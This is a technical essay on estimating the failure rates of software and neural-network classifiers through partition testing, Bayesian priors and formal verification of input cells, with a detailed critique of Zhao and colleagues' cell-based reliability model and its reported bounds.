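All these bounds require independent tests, correct weights and a reliable oracle. Bishop and Povyakalo list similar conditions from IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems.

Independence is plausible for a reactor protection system, which normally resets after each shutdown and so starts every test in the same state. It is less plausible if the tester produces the 100 tests in each cell by slightly altering one input, since near-copies tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 100 tests in a cell count as only one, and the pooled bound for the 62,500 cells rises from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the assessment instead of assuming it, and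 gives conservative bounds for tests that reveal no failures.

If an oracle misses one failure in ten at random, dividing the bound by 0.9 is enough to correct for this. It is much worse if the oracle never detects a certain kind of failure, because then no number of passes can bound the rate of those failures.

Wrong weights can also make the bound much too low, especially when they underestimate a rarely used subdomain. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, a system faces five kinds of demand and passes 3,000 tests allocated in proportion to their expected frequencies, which gives a 95% bound of 0.001. The rarest kind is expected to make up 0.2% of demands and gets six tests. If it turns out to make up 10.2%, the true bound is 0.040. Running 300 extra tests on that kind beforehand would have limited the bound to 0.0022, and running 300 extra tests on each of the five kinds would have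 kept it at 0.001.

Proportional allocation is therefore best only when the tester trusts the weights. Otherwise, a few more tests in the rare subdomains protect against errors in the weights with little extra effort. Bishop and Povyakalo also warn against an older formula, by Ehrenberger, that multiplies ln(1/α) by Σ p_i²/n_i. The sum resembles the variance of a stratified estimate, and the formula averages over the subdomains instead of using the worst one. In their example, it gives a failure rate several times too low.

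### Bayesian estimates after tests without failures

A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, the prior, and updates it as tests pass. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) gave formulas that combine random test results with the input distribution and prior assumptions about the probability of failure. An assessor can adjust the estimate if the assumed input distribution changes, so Miller and colleagues recommended the method for reusable software, whose next user may have different needs, as well as for life-critical applications.

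Littlewood and Wright use a beta distribution as the prior, and the assessor chooses its two parameters, a and b. After n passes the parameters become a and b + n, and the average failure rate under the updated distribution is a/(a + b + n). The prior is uniform when a and b are both 1. With this uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 passes to be 99% sure that θ is below 0.001, one fewer than the confidence bound requires.

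The Bayesian statement is about the program itself, so the assessor can also use it to predict future runs. With a uniform prior, a program that has passed n tests will pass the next m runs with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 passes, it has about a 50% chance of completing another 4,602 runs without a failure. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 99% confidence in a rate below 0.001 as near certainty that the system will work for its whole service life.

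Littlewood and Wright also use the prior to decide what to do when a test fails. Developers would normally repair the fault and start again, but a tester who repeats the same 4,603-test trial often enough will eventually see any program pass, even without repairs. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the earlier failure as evidence against the repaired program. If the first failure comes on test 1,000, the new version has to pass 5,635 tests instead of 4,602. If it comes on the last test, 2,033 more passes are enough. They do not allow for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault.

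The close agreement with the confidence bound depends on the uniform prior. An assessor who starts with a = 1 and b = 9,999 is 99% sure that θ is below 0.00046 before running any tests, and 1,000 passes lower this bound only to 0.00042. Almost all of the claim comes from the prior, so the assessor needs separate evidence for the prior.

Priors need particular care when there are many cells. Suppose the assessor gives each of the 62,500 cells an independent uniform prior. After 100 passes in every cell, the estimated failure rate is 1/102, or about 1%, in each cell and therefore for the whole network. A single uniform prior on the network's overall failure rate would give 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ after the same tests.

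Independent uniform priors on 62,500 cells, though apparently uninformative, amount to near-certainty that the network fails on about half of its inputs, because the average of so many independent rates is almost sure to be very close to 0.5. Setting a to 1/62,500 in each cell, with b = 1, brings the estimate back to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. However, this prior puts the average failure rate at 0.000016 before the first test, and the assessor would have to justify that figure.

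## What changes when a cell is formally verified instead of sampled?

Formally verifying a cell proves that a neural network gives every input in it the same label. If that label is also right for every input, the cell contains no failures and needs no further tests. If such cells cover 90% of use, an assessor needs only a tenth as many passing tests to support the same reliability claim. But the proof gives no evidence that the labels are right, and an assessor who checks them by random sampling needs as many tests as before.

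### The same-output theorem

Hamlet and Taylor asked what would follow if a program literally treated all the inputs in a subdomain alike. They grouped inputs by both the output the program gives and the output the specification requires, and called each combination an intersection class. For the triangle program, one class contains the isosceles triangles that the program calls isosceles, and another contains the isosceles triangles that it calls scalene. An extra group contains the inputs that should produce an output but don't.

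Every intersection class is homogeneous, meaning that the program is right on the whole class if the two outputs match and wrong on the whole class if they differ. Hamlet and Taylor proved that if a tester runs one test from every nonempty class and all the tests pass, the program is correct. Any nonempty class with differing outputs would have produced a failure, so every input must lie in a class where the outputs match.

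The classes are hard to find. To use the theorem on the triangle program, the tester must know whether the program calls any isosceles triangle scalene, and no number of correctly classified triangles can show that it never does. A tester who could show that all the mismatched classes are empty would already have proved the program correct and would not need to run the tests. Hamlet and Taylor called this partition "perfectly useless for testing".

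### What a proof about one cell establishes

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. For a cell, the property is that the network scores one particular label higher than all the others. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, verifiers in practice search for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Otherwise, it may find one or run out of time.

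Suppose a verifier proves that a network labels every input in a cell "stop sign". Every intersection class with a different network output is then empty within that cell. The remaining inputs may still belong to different classes, because the correct label could be a stop sign, a speed limit or something else. Homogeneity requires both the network's output and the correct label given by the specification to be the same throughout the cell. The proof establishes only the first, so evidence for the second has to come from elsewhere.

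| | One true label in the cell | Several true labels in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label proved constant | Network fails on all inputs or none | Network fails on every input whose true label differs from its own |
| Network's label not proved constant | Failure rate can be anything from 0 to 1 | Failure rate can be anything from 0 to 1 |

If the network's label and the true label are both constant across a cell, checking one input with a known true label shows whether the network is right or wrong on the whole cell. If the true label varies, proving that the network's label is constant also proves that the network makes mistakes in that cell.

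For some networks, engineers can write the requirement as a formula, for instance that a controller must never accelerate when an obstacle is closer than a given distance. A verifier can then check directly whether the network meets the requirement throughout the cell. No such formula specifies which images show a stop sign, so researchers usually verify local robustness for image classifiers instead. They take an input whose correct label they know and try to prove that the network gives that label to every input within a small distance of it. This assumes that the label is correct for all of those inputs.

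A proof can also be wrong about the network as it runs on a computer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Rounding can change the network's answer for inputs very close to the boundary between two labels.

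Verifiers may also contain faults. In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns ten for a correct one. The judges generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the judges accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

### How many tests a proof can save

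Let v be the combined weight of the cells that the assessor has verified and that have the right label throughout. These cells never fail. If the network fails at rate θ_r on inputs from the rest of the domain, its overall failure rate is

θ = (1 − v)θ_r.

The assessor now draws n tests from the operational profile, but keeps only inputs that fall outside the verified cells. If all n pass, the usual bound applies to θ_r, so θ_r is at most ln(1/α)/n. Multiplying by 1 − v gives

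θ ≤ (1 − v) ln(1/α)/n.

Claiming a failure rate below one in a million with 99% confidence normally takes about 4.6 million passing tests, but only about 460,000 when v = 0.9.

The number of tests falls in proportion to v, so verifying half of use only halves it. Ben Nasr Omri calculated that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion at 99.99% confidence requires about 9.2 billion passes, or 10,660 days of testing at ten tests per second. Verifying 90% of use would reduce this to 1,066 days, or nearly three years, and verifying 99.9% would reduce it to less than 11 days.

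Verification improves the bound only if the assessor moves the tests to the unverified cells. If they keep drawing n tests from the whole profile, only about (1 − v)n will fall outside the verified cells. That factor of 1 − v cancels the one from the unverified cells' share of the profile, so the bound is the same as without verification.

Verification also makes an estimated failure rate more precise. When failures are rare, the variance of the estimate falls from about θ/n to about (1 − v)θ/n. Proportional allocation cannot reduce the variance nearly as much in this case. Neyman's allocation can, but only if the tester knows which subdomains never fail. A proof provides that knowledge if its label is right.

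Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, applied verified regions to a different kind of bound, which allows some tests to fail and adds a safety margin to the observed error rate. They assume that the network makes no errors in the verified region, that the region was fixed independently of the test sample, and that its weight, v, is known. For large samples, their formula divides the margin by about √(1 + v), which shrinks it by 27% when v is 0.9 and by only 29% when v is 1. They acknowledge that the result for v = 1 is not the best possible, since no margin should remain when the whole domain is free of errors. The gain is small partly because they draw the tests from the whole distribution instead of concentrating them on the unverified part. Their proof omits a term for samples in the verified region, which can make the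 bound slightly too low at very high confidence levels.

The assessor can estimate v from a log of past use, like any other weight. Moderate errors are tolerable. If the unverified part accounts for 12% of use instead of 10%, the bound rises by only a fifth.

An assessor who can describe the input distribution mathematically can also calculate such weights. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. They sample inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, use the samples to divide the input space into regions, and refine the regions step by step. This method could help with cells that fail verification, because a counterexample shows that a cell contains a different output but not how often users would encounter it.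 The guarantee holds only if the assumed distribution is right.

### When the verified label is wrong

A verified cell with the wrong label fails on every input, so it adds its whole weight to the failure rate. If μ is the fraction of verified use for which the label is wrong, and v now stands for the weight of all verified cells, the overall failure rate is

θ = vμ + (1 − v)θ_r.

To claim a rate below one in a million, the assessor therefore has to show that μ is extremely small. An obvious way is to draw m inputs from the verified cells, following the operational profile, and compare each one's true label with the network's. But this is just an ordinary test. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for partition tests gives

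θ ≤ ln(1/α) × the larger of v/m and (1 − v)/n.

A bound of one in a million at 99% confidence requires m = 4.6 million × v and n = 4.6 million × (1 − v), which add up to 4.6 million for any v.

| Verified weight v | Tests outside verified cells | Sampled label checks inside them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 million | 0 | 4.6 million |
| 0.5 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 4.6 million |
| 0.9 | 460,000 | 4.1 million | 4.6 million |
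| 0.99 | 46,000 | 4.6 million | 4.6 million |

Verification has not reduced the number of labels to check, because the calculation does not use the proofs. To benefit from them, the assessor needs separate grounds for believing that each cell has a single true label. One check per verified cell is then enough. In the two-input network with 62,500 equally used cells, verifying 90% of them would leave 56,250 labels to check instead of 4.1 million. The advantage would shrink as the number of verified cells grew, and would disappear above about four million.

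One check per cell can fail to reveal that a cell contains more than one true label. Suppose that in 1% of the verified cells, by weight, a small corner has a different true label from the rest, and that the corner accounts for 1% of the cell's use. A single check will nearly always land outside the corner and pass. With v = 0.9, these corners alone produce a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 90 times the target.

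Verification can miss cells in which the true label changes. If the network's boundary between two labels follows the true boundary, the network's label also changes inside such a cell, and the cell fails verification. But if the network has put its boundary in the wrong place, its label may be constant throughout the cell, and the verifier will pass it. Verification is therefore least informative about the specification where the network has learned it incorrectly.

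### Partial proofs of ordinary programs

Ben Nasr Omri's thesis combined proofs with stratified testing for ordinary software. It used KeY, a tool for proving that Java programs meet a formal specification. KeY runs a program on symbols instead of particular values, which separates the inputs into groups that follow different paths through the code. It then tries to prove each path correct. A path is "closed" if its proof is completed and "open" if not.

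The specification is a formula, so a closed path has both halves of homogeneity, which a verified cell may lack. The method covers each path's inputs with boxes and samples within them to calculate how often users take that path. It then tests only the open paths and takes the results for the closed ones from the proofs.

Even for proved code, the method's reliability estimate for each path includes the chance that the hardware is unavailable, that a network connection fails, or that an unproved component called by the path goes wrong. A fully verified program on a machine that is available 90% of the time therefore has a reliability of at most 0.9. A verified cell's reliability is limited in the same way, because a proof about a neural network doesn't cover a faulty camera or the code that prepares its images.

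The thesis illustrates partial proofs with a small banking program. After ben Nasr Omri inserted a fault into the method that looks up an account, KeY proved two of the method's paths, which handle 8% and 36% of calls, but not the third, which handles the other 56%. With 90% availability, the estimated reliability is 0.9 × (0.08 + 0.36), or about 0.40. This estimate counts every call on the unproved path as a failure, so it is a worst case until someone tests that path.

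The thesis also gives the estimate a "confidence" equal to the share of use on closed paths. This should be 0.44, but the thesis prints 1 − 0.58, apparently taking 0.58 from the open path of another method in the same program. This "confidence" is v in the notation used here, not a statistical confidence level. With v at 0.44, 56% of the usual tests would still have to be run. The thesis does not measure how many tests partial proofs save.

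The method's measured savings come from two other parts, which use no proofs. One is the adaptive allocation of tests, which ben Nasr Omri tried on faulty versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance program and a European Space Agency program for describing antenna layouts. He concluded that proportional allocation would need 71% more tests on the first program and 57% more on the second to give equally accurate estimates.

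These percentages are hard to interpret. They come from ratios of typical error, which usually falls with the square root of the number of tests. A ratio of 1.71 would therefore normally mean nearly three times as many tests, not 71% more. The adaptive method also beat an allocation based on the true failure rates by 32% and 23%, which is hard to explain if both estimates are unbiased.

The other part uses program paths as subdomains. For a simulated robot moving across a windy grid, dividing the inputs by path reduced the number of tests needed from 14,762 to 6,845, at 99% confidence with a margin of error of 0.001. For a component of the Mars Exploration Rovers' flight software, the number fell only from 13,089 to 12,804. The comparison method used two subdomains, while the robot program had 614 paths and the rover component had 122.

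Tightening the margin from 0.01 to 0.0001 should require about 10,000 times as many tests, but the published test counts rise by less than 50%. Ben Nasr Omri attributes this to the method reducing variance. The results suggest that subdomains based on the code can greatly reduce the number of tests needed for one program and barely reduce it for another, but they are weak evidence for the size of the reduction.

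The thesis also criticizes earlier methods that run a single test on each path. A fault can slightly shift the boundary between two paths, so that a few inputs follow the wrong one. Most inputs on that path still produce correct outputs, so a single test will probably miss the fault. Verified cells can have the same problem when a true boundary cuts off a corner of the cell.

### When analysis takes too long

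Systematic testing may be a bad use of time even with a perfect partition. Böhme and Paul compared random testing with an idealized systematic method that knows a partition into homogeneous subdomains and tests exactly one input from each, in random order. A random test takes one unit of time, while a systematic test takes c units because it includes the analysis needed to find the subdomain. Both figures include the time to check the output.

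They measure progress by x, the share of all possible inputs that lie in subdomains with at least one test. They call x the "degree of confidence", but it measures coverage. If none of these subdomains fails, the program is correct on a fraction x of its inputs.

In one example, there are 100 equal subdomains and c is 2, so a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 80 units of time, the systematic method has tested 40 subdomains and covered 40% of the inputs. Random testing has run 80 tests and covered about 55%, even though some tests landed in the same subdomain. As coverage rises, more and more random tests land in subdomains that have already been tested. Both methods reach about 80% after 160 units, and the systematic method is ahead from then on.

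With k equal subdomains, the systematic method needs xkc units to cover a fraction x. In that time, random testing misses a given subdomain with probability (1 − 1/k)^(xkc), which is about e^(−xc) when k is large. Setting this equal to 1 − x gives the largest c at which the systematic method still keeps up:

c = −ln(1 − x)/x.

This is about 2.6 for 90% coverage and 4.65 for 99%. For subdomains of any sizes, Böhme and Paul derived an approximate upper limit of

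c = 1/(ex(1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718. The limit is 4.1 at 90% coverage, 37 at 99% and about 370,000 at 99.9999%. So if a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is 90% coverage, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds. The number of subdomains does not appear in the formula. If analysis takes longer for larger programs, there must be some size beyond which random testing is faster.

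Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, added 24,000 simulations with 1,000 subdomains and four patterns of subdomain sizes. At 99% coverage, the systematic method always lost its advantage before c exceeded 7, below the theoretical limit of 37. When the aim was instead to find errors and most subdomains were tiny, random testing found fewer than three of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still do as well. These tiny subdomains resemble the hidden ones in Hamlet and Taylor's simulations.

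Böhme and Paul also proposed a hybrid method, which begins with random tests and switches to systematic ones when random testing is expected to take longer than c to reach a new subdomain. In the simulations, it generally matched or beat the better of the two methods. Starting with random tests also makes sense for neural networks, because failures found early may lead the developer to retrain the network, and proofs about the old version would then no longer apply.

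An assessor cannot use their formula directly to decide how long to spend verifying a cell. Their model counts a whole subdomain as correct once one random input from it passes, because subdomains in the model are homogeneous. An assessor who doesn't know whether a cell is homogeneous cannot draw that conclusion from one passing test. The fair comparison is between the time a proof takes and the time needed to run the passing tests it would replace.

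### How long can a verifier spend on a cell?

Suppose a claim requires N passing tests without verification. If the assessor verifies a cell of weight p and has good evidence for its label, they can drop pN tests. Verification saves time only if the proof, the label check and any failed attempts together take less time than running those pN tests.

For the 62,500 equally used cells and a target of one in a million at 99% confidence, each verified cell saves about 74 tests. Those tests take 0.74 seconds if a machine can run and check each one in 10 milliseconds, or about 12 minutes if a person needs ten seconds to label each input.

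The rules of the 2026 verification competition give a sense of how much time current tools may need. Each benchmark is a set of related problems with a combined time limit of six hours. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of six problems with an hour each, or 100 problems with 3.6 minutes each. A tool may finish much sooner than these limits. Most of the tools ran on a cloud machine with a graphics processor.

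Spending the full 3.6 minutes on each of the 62,500 cells would take 156 days on one machine. Spreading the six-hour limit across them would allow 0.35 seconds per cell. The table compares 3.6 minutes with the testing time that one verified cell would save.

| Target failure rate (99% confidence) | Tests saved per cell | Time saved at 10 ms per test | Time saved at 10 s per test |
|---|---|---|---|
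| One in a million | 74 | 0.74 seconds | 12 minutes |
| One in a billion | 74,000 | 12 minutes | 8.5 days |

At the first target, with automatic checking, a 3.6-minute proof takes nearly 300 times as long as the tests it replaces. If a person has to label the inputs, the proof is faster as long as at least about 30% of proof attempts succeed. At the second target, the proof is faster even with automatic checking. Verification therefore makes most sense where testing alone is least practical, when a person must label the inputs or the reliability target is very demanding.

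When cells are used unequally, proofs are most worthwhile for the busiest ones. With automatic checking and a target of one in a million, a 3.6-minute proof is worth attempting only for a cell that accounts for at least 0.47% of use, and no more than 213 cells can meet that threshold. An assessor can start with the busiest cell and stop when the next proof would take longer than the tests it replaces.

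Proof times also vary from cell to cell. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on a network's outputs over the whole cell. If these limits are too loose to show whether the cell passes, it splits the problem into smaller cases and recalculates the limits for each. A cell far from any change of label may need little splitting, while a cell close to one may use all the available time and remain unverified. If users' inputs often fall in such cells, v will stay low even when most cells pass.

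*Out of the Shadows* (2025) notes that verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative values with zero, so no known method is fast on every such problem. Many verifiers approximate the set of possible outputs, but these approximations tend to become too loose in large networks with many inputs.

The number of cells grows even faster. Dividing the brightness range of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image into two parts produces about 10²³⁶ cells. Nobody needs to verify cells whose inputs never occur in use. But if use is spread thinly over the remaining cells, even millions of proofs may cover very little of it, and the assessor will have to run almost as many tests as before.

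## How does a cell-based reliability model for neural networks use partition testing?

The reliability model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2021 divides a neural network's input space into small cells and uses them as the subdomains for a stratified estimate. Once a cell has a label, a machine can run any number of tests in it without a person labelling the new inputs, whereas ordinary partition testing lacks this advantage. But many cells may contain no labelled input, and the network's own outputs then determine which label counts as correct. In all three of the paper's two-dimensional examples, the estimated failure rate was lower than the network's error rate on held-out data.

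### From labelled points to a failure rate

The main example is a public challenge from the company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the network gives it one of two labels, which might stand for a red or a green traffic light. Zhao and colleagues want an upper bound on λ, the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. They write it as

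λ = Σ Op_i λ_i,

where Op_i is the weight of cell i and λ_i is its failure rate. This is θ = Σ p_iθ_i in different letters.

The assessor first chooses a cell size. Yang and colleagues observed in 2020 that in several image datasets, images with different true labels are always at least a certain distance apart, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate or pixel. A cell narrower than this distance cannot contain two of the dataset's points with different labels. Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance at 0.004013 for the Siemens data and chose a cell width of 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

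The assessor then calculates the weights using kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped probability density on each data point and adds these densities together to approximate the operational profile. A cell's weight is the estimated density at its centre times its area, 0.000016. The assessor estimates the uncertainty in each weight by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

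The next step is to give each cell a true label, for which the model distinguishes three kinds of cell.

- A normal cell contains data points that all have the same label, and the cell takes that label.
- An empty cell contains no data points. The assessor runs the network on random inputs from the cell and takes its most frequent answer as the true label.
- A cross-boundary cell contains data points with different labels. It gets no label, and the assessor assumes that the network fails on every input in it.

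In normal and empty cells, the assessor then draws inputs uniformly and runs the network on them. The estimated failure rate, θ̂_i, is the fraction of the network's answers that differ from the cell's label. This took about 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for all 62,500 cells.

Finally, the assessor adds up p̂_iθ̂_i over the cells, where p̂_i is the estimated weight. The variance of the sum is

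Σ [p̂_i² Var(θ̂_i) + θ̂_i² Var(p̂_i) + Var(p̂_i) Var(θ̂_i)].

The first term is the usual variance of a stratified estimate, and the other two allow for errors in the weights. The assessor treats the sum as normally distributed and adds 1.96 standard deviations to get a 97.5% upper bound.

### The six assumptions and their classical counterparts

Zhao and colleagues state six assumptions, and each corresponds to a condition in the older work on partition testing.

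| Classical condition | Assumption in the cell model (with its number in the paper) |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous subdomains | A minimum distance separates inputs with different true labels, and the data reveal it (2). Any cell smaller than this has a single true label (4). |
| Known weights | The dataset is a random sample of inputs in use (3). |
| Tests within a subdomain follow the profile | Inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed (6). |
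| Independence | The errors in all the cells' weights and failure rates are independent (1). |
| A reliable oracle | In every cell, the network does better than random guessing (5). |

The model comes closest to meeting the third condition. A smooth profile hardly changes across a cell 0.004 wide, so drawing inputs uniformly is reasonable in the two-dimensional example. It is harder to defend for images, where natural variation comes from factors such as lighting rather than from independent noise in every pixel. Zhao and colleagues accept that other distributions may be needed. In their 2025 paper on self-driving cars, they mention importance sampling for a similar problem. Testers generate cases within a driving scenario from a convenient distribution, then weight each result by how much more or less often the case occurs in use than in the tests.

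The model assumes only one part of homogeneity, that the true label is constant across a cell. The network's label can still vary, so the assessor has to run many tests in each cell. A verifier proves only the other part, that the network's label is constant across the cell.

Even that half cannot hold everywhere in the square if every point has a true label. If the true boundary runs from one side of the square to the opposite side, it passes through at least 250 cells, one in each column, unless it follows the grid lines. These are 0.4% of the cells, but scoring them all as failures would add about 0.004 to the estimated failure rate, which is only 0.0049 in this example. The rule for cross-boundary cells does not apply to them, because the assessor chose the cell width so that no cell would contain two data points with different labels. The rule can apply only when new data arrive.

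The minimum distance also depends on how much data the assessor has, because if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, collecting more of them will keep reducing the smallest observed distance. In Zhao and colleagues' densest example, the minimum is about 0.002, half that of the other two. They recommend recalculating the partition whenever the estimate changes significantly. The assumption of a minimum distance is more plausible for photographs of distinct objects, since there may be no real image halfway between a cat and a lorry.

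The weights are estimates, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind them may not represent actual use. Developers often collect training data with similar numbers of examples of every class, even if some classes rarely occur in use. Unlabelled records of actual use would be better. The estimated profile is also coarse. Its hills have a standard deviation of 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell, so neighbouring cells get nearly equal weights and the profile would not show a small cluster of frequently used cells.

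That smoothing also undermines the independence assumption. If one cell's weight is too high, its neighbours' weights probably are too, because the same data points determine all of them. The random tests in different cells are independent, since a machine draws them separately, but testing is only one source of error. Zhao and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify in practice and say they made it largely to keep the mathematics tractable.

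The oracle is the weakest part of the model. In a normal cell, the assessor checks every test against a real label, which works provided that the label applies to the whole cell. An empty cell has no real label, so the assessor treats the network's own majority answer as correct. Suppose there are two possible labels and the network is wrong on 90% of an empty cell's inputs. The majority answer is then the wrong label, so the assessor counts the 90% as successes and reports a failure rate of 10%. With enough samples, the estimate for an empty cell is the smaller of θ_i and 1 − θ_i, which is zero if the network is wrong on the whole cell.

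The assumption that the network beats random guessing rules this out when there are two labels, because it makes θ_i less than one half. With ten labels, the assumption is too weak. A network that gives the right label 30% of the time and one particular wrong label 70% of the time easily beats random guessing, but the vote still picks the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues call the assumption strong and suggest that people may have to label regions where the network performs very badly. Those regions are hard to find because a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell looks exactly like one that is always right.

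### Why were the estimates below the test errors?

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to the Siemens data, two other synthetic sets of points, and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Dataset | Cells assessed | Test error | Average over cells, equally weighted | Estimate weighted by use | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
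| Siemens points | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse synthetic points | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.008319 |
| Dense synthetic points | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.005252 |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | none given |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | none given |

The estimate is less than a third of the test error for the Siemens data and about a tenth for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness, since small changes to an input seldom change the answer. The average over cells is therefore low. Weighting by use raises it somewhat in the Siemens example, because the boundary between the labels runs through the most heavily used part of the square.

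This explains why the two averages differ, but not why both are so far from the test error. If the test points are a random sample of use, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ. Two sound estimates of λ should differ only by chance, however robust the network is, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the true failure rate were 0.0049, a test set of 1,000 points would contain 18 or more errors less than once in 100,000 times.

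Empty cells offer a simpler explanation for the gap in the Siemens example. Each data point can fill at most one cell, so filling even half of the 62,500 cells would take more than 31,000 points. In an empty cell, the estimate counts as errors only the inputs on which the network's answer differs from its majority answer for that cell. These occur where the network's label changes inside the cell, so the estimate depends on where the network's boundary lies, not on whether that boundary is correct. If the network were wrong throughout about 820 empty cells of average weight, 1.3% of the total, those cells would account for the whole gap.

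The normal cells may also make the network look more reliable than it is, because their labels come from points it was trained on, and a network usually does well close to its training examples. In all three two-dimensional examples, the estimate lies between the training error, which was at most 0.0037, and the test error. Smoothing the profile could lower the estimate further by moving weight from the area around the boundary, where inputs are common, to areas where inputs are less common and the network rarely fails.

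A partition tester could check for these problems by having a person label a few hundred randomly chosen inputs from empty cells. If the network were wrong on 2% of them, the labels would make that clear, whereas millions of automatic tests in the same cells could never show it.

### Are the upper bounds right?

The paper gives a variance of 0.000004 for the Siemens estimate, so the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the upper bound would be 0.0049 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088. The printed bound is 0.004899, which results from using 0.000004 as the standard deviation. The other two examples have the same discrepancy. If their printed variances were correct, the bounds would be 0.0156 instead of 0.0083 and 0.0080 instead of 0.0053.

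The mistake appears to be in the column's heading, not in the bounds. With hills as wide as those in the Siemens example, no cell can have more than about four times the average weight. The variance formula then gives less than 0.000001 even if every weight is uncertain by 100%, so 0.000004 cannot be a variance. A longer paper by an overlapping team, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022), reprints the three rows unchanged and still calls the figures variances.

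The bounds follow from the formula, but they are implausibly tight. The Siemens bound is less than 0.2% above the estimate. An assessor using ordinary random testing would need about 300 million labelled inputs to estimate a failure rate of 0.0049 as precisely. The model achieves this precision with automatic tests, but the number of tests does not reflect errors in the labels.

Dropping the independence assumption would not be enough to fix this. If the errors in all 62,500 cells were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times larger (the square root of 62,500). The upper bound would then be about 0.007, still well below the test error of 0.018. The variance formula also has no term for wrong labels, which are probably the most important source of error.

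### Images

A grid over the pixels of an image would have far too many cells, so Zhao and colleagues first compressed each image with a variational auto-encoder. This network reduces an image to a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an approximate image. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided the space of these numbers into cells. For each cell, they generated images and measured how often small random changes to the pixels led to a wrong label.

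They could assess only the cells with the highest estimated weights. Even if each of the eight numbers used for MNIST ranged only from 0 to 1, there would be 100 million cells of width 0.1, and the 170,000 they assessed would be 0.17% of the total. They suggest assessing enough cells to cover 99% of use and treating the rest as certain failures. This is safe, but it adds 0.01 to the estimated failure probability, which is nearly half of the test error on MNIST.

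The image estimates were higher than the test errors, by about half for MNIST and nearly threefold for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks' lack of robustness, which means they often mislabel slightly altered images. This weakness raises the failure rate in use only if such images occur there, and random noise in every pixel may be much rarer in use than in the tests. The auto-encoder's images may also be blurrier than the photographs the network was trained on, which could cause further errors.

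Dong and colleagues replaced the partition for images with a sample. They still compress the images to estimate how common each kind is, but then select k of them at random, with replacement, and test small changes around each one. Since these neighbourhoods are centred on actual data, they can overlap and do not cover the input space, so they no longer form a partition. The estimate is a weighted average,

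θ̂ = Σ w_iθ̂_i / Σ w_i,

where w_i is the estimated density of the profile at image i. A seventh assumption treats the choice of images as the only important source of uncertainty, and leaves out errors in the weights and in the individual failure rates.

This estimator counts frequency of use twice. If the images are a random sample of use, as the paper assumes, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, so a simple average would be correct. Suppose 90% of images come from one region and 10% from another of the same size, so that the first is nine times as dense. Weighting by density cuts the second region's share from 10% to 1.2%. If the network fails on 20% of inputs in the second region and none in the first, the true failure rate is 2%, but the estimate is 0.24%. The weights would be appropriate if the assessor had chosen the neighbourhoods evenly across the input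 space.

Between the two papers, the estimate for an MNIST network with the same training and test errors fell from 0.037 to 0.00047, which is a fiftieth of the test error. The estimate for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.23 to 0.32. The second paper changed the neighbourhoods as well as the estimator, so double counting may not be the only reason for these differences.

The new estimates can also rank networks differently from test error. Dong and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on deliberately perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. Its estimated failure rate fell from 0.32 to 0.10, but its test error rose from 0.085 to 0.163. A user whose images resemble the test set would therefore get almost twice as many errors from the retrained network, despite its better estimate. In a test with a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, by contrast, adversarial training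 reduced the network's accuracy so much that its estimated reliability also got worse.

To measure failure rates too low for ordinary sampling, both papers use a method that Webb and colleagues published in 2019. It keeps the samples closest to being misclassified, generates new samples around them, and repeats. If each round keeps the nearest tenth, eighteen rounds correspond to a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Dong and colleagues report a misclassification probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ in the neighbourhood of one MNIST image. A formal verifier could not prove that this neighbourhood contained no misclassified inputs.

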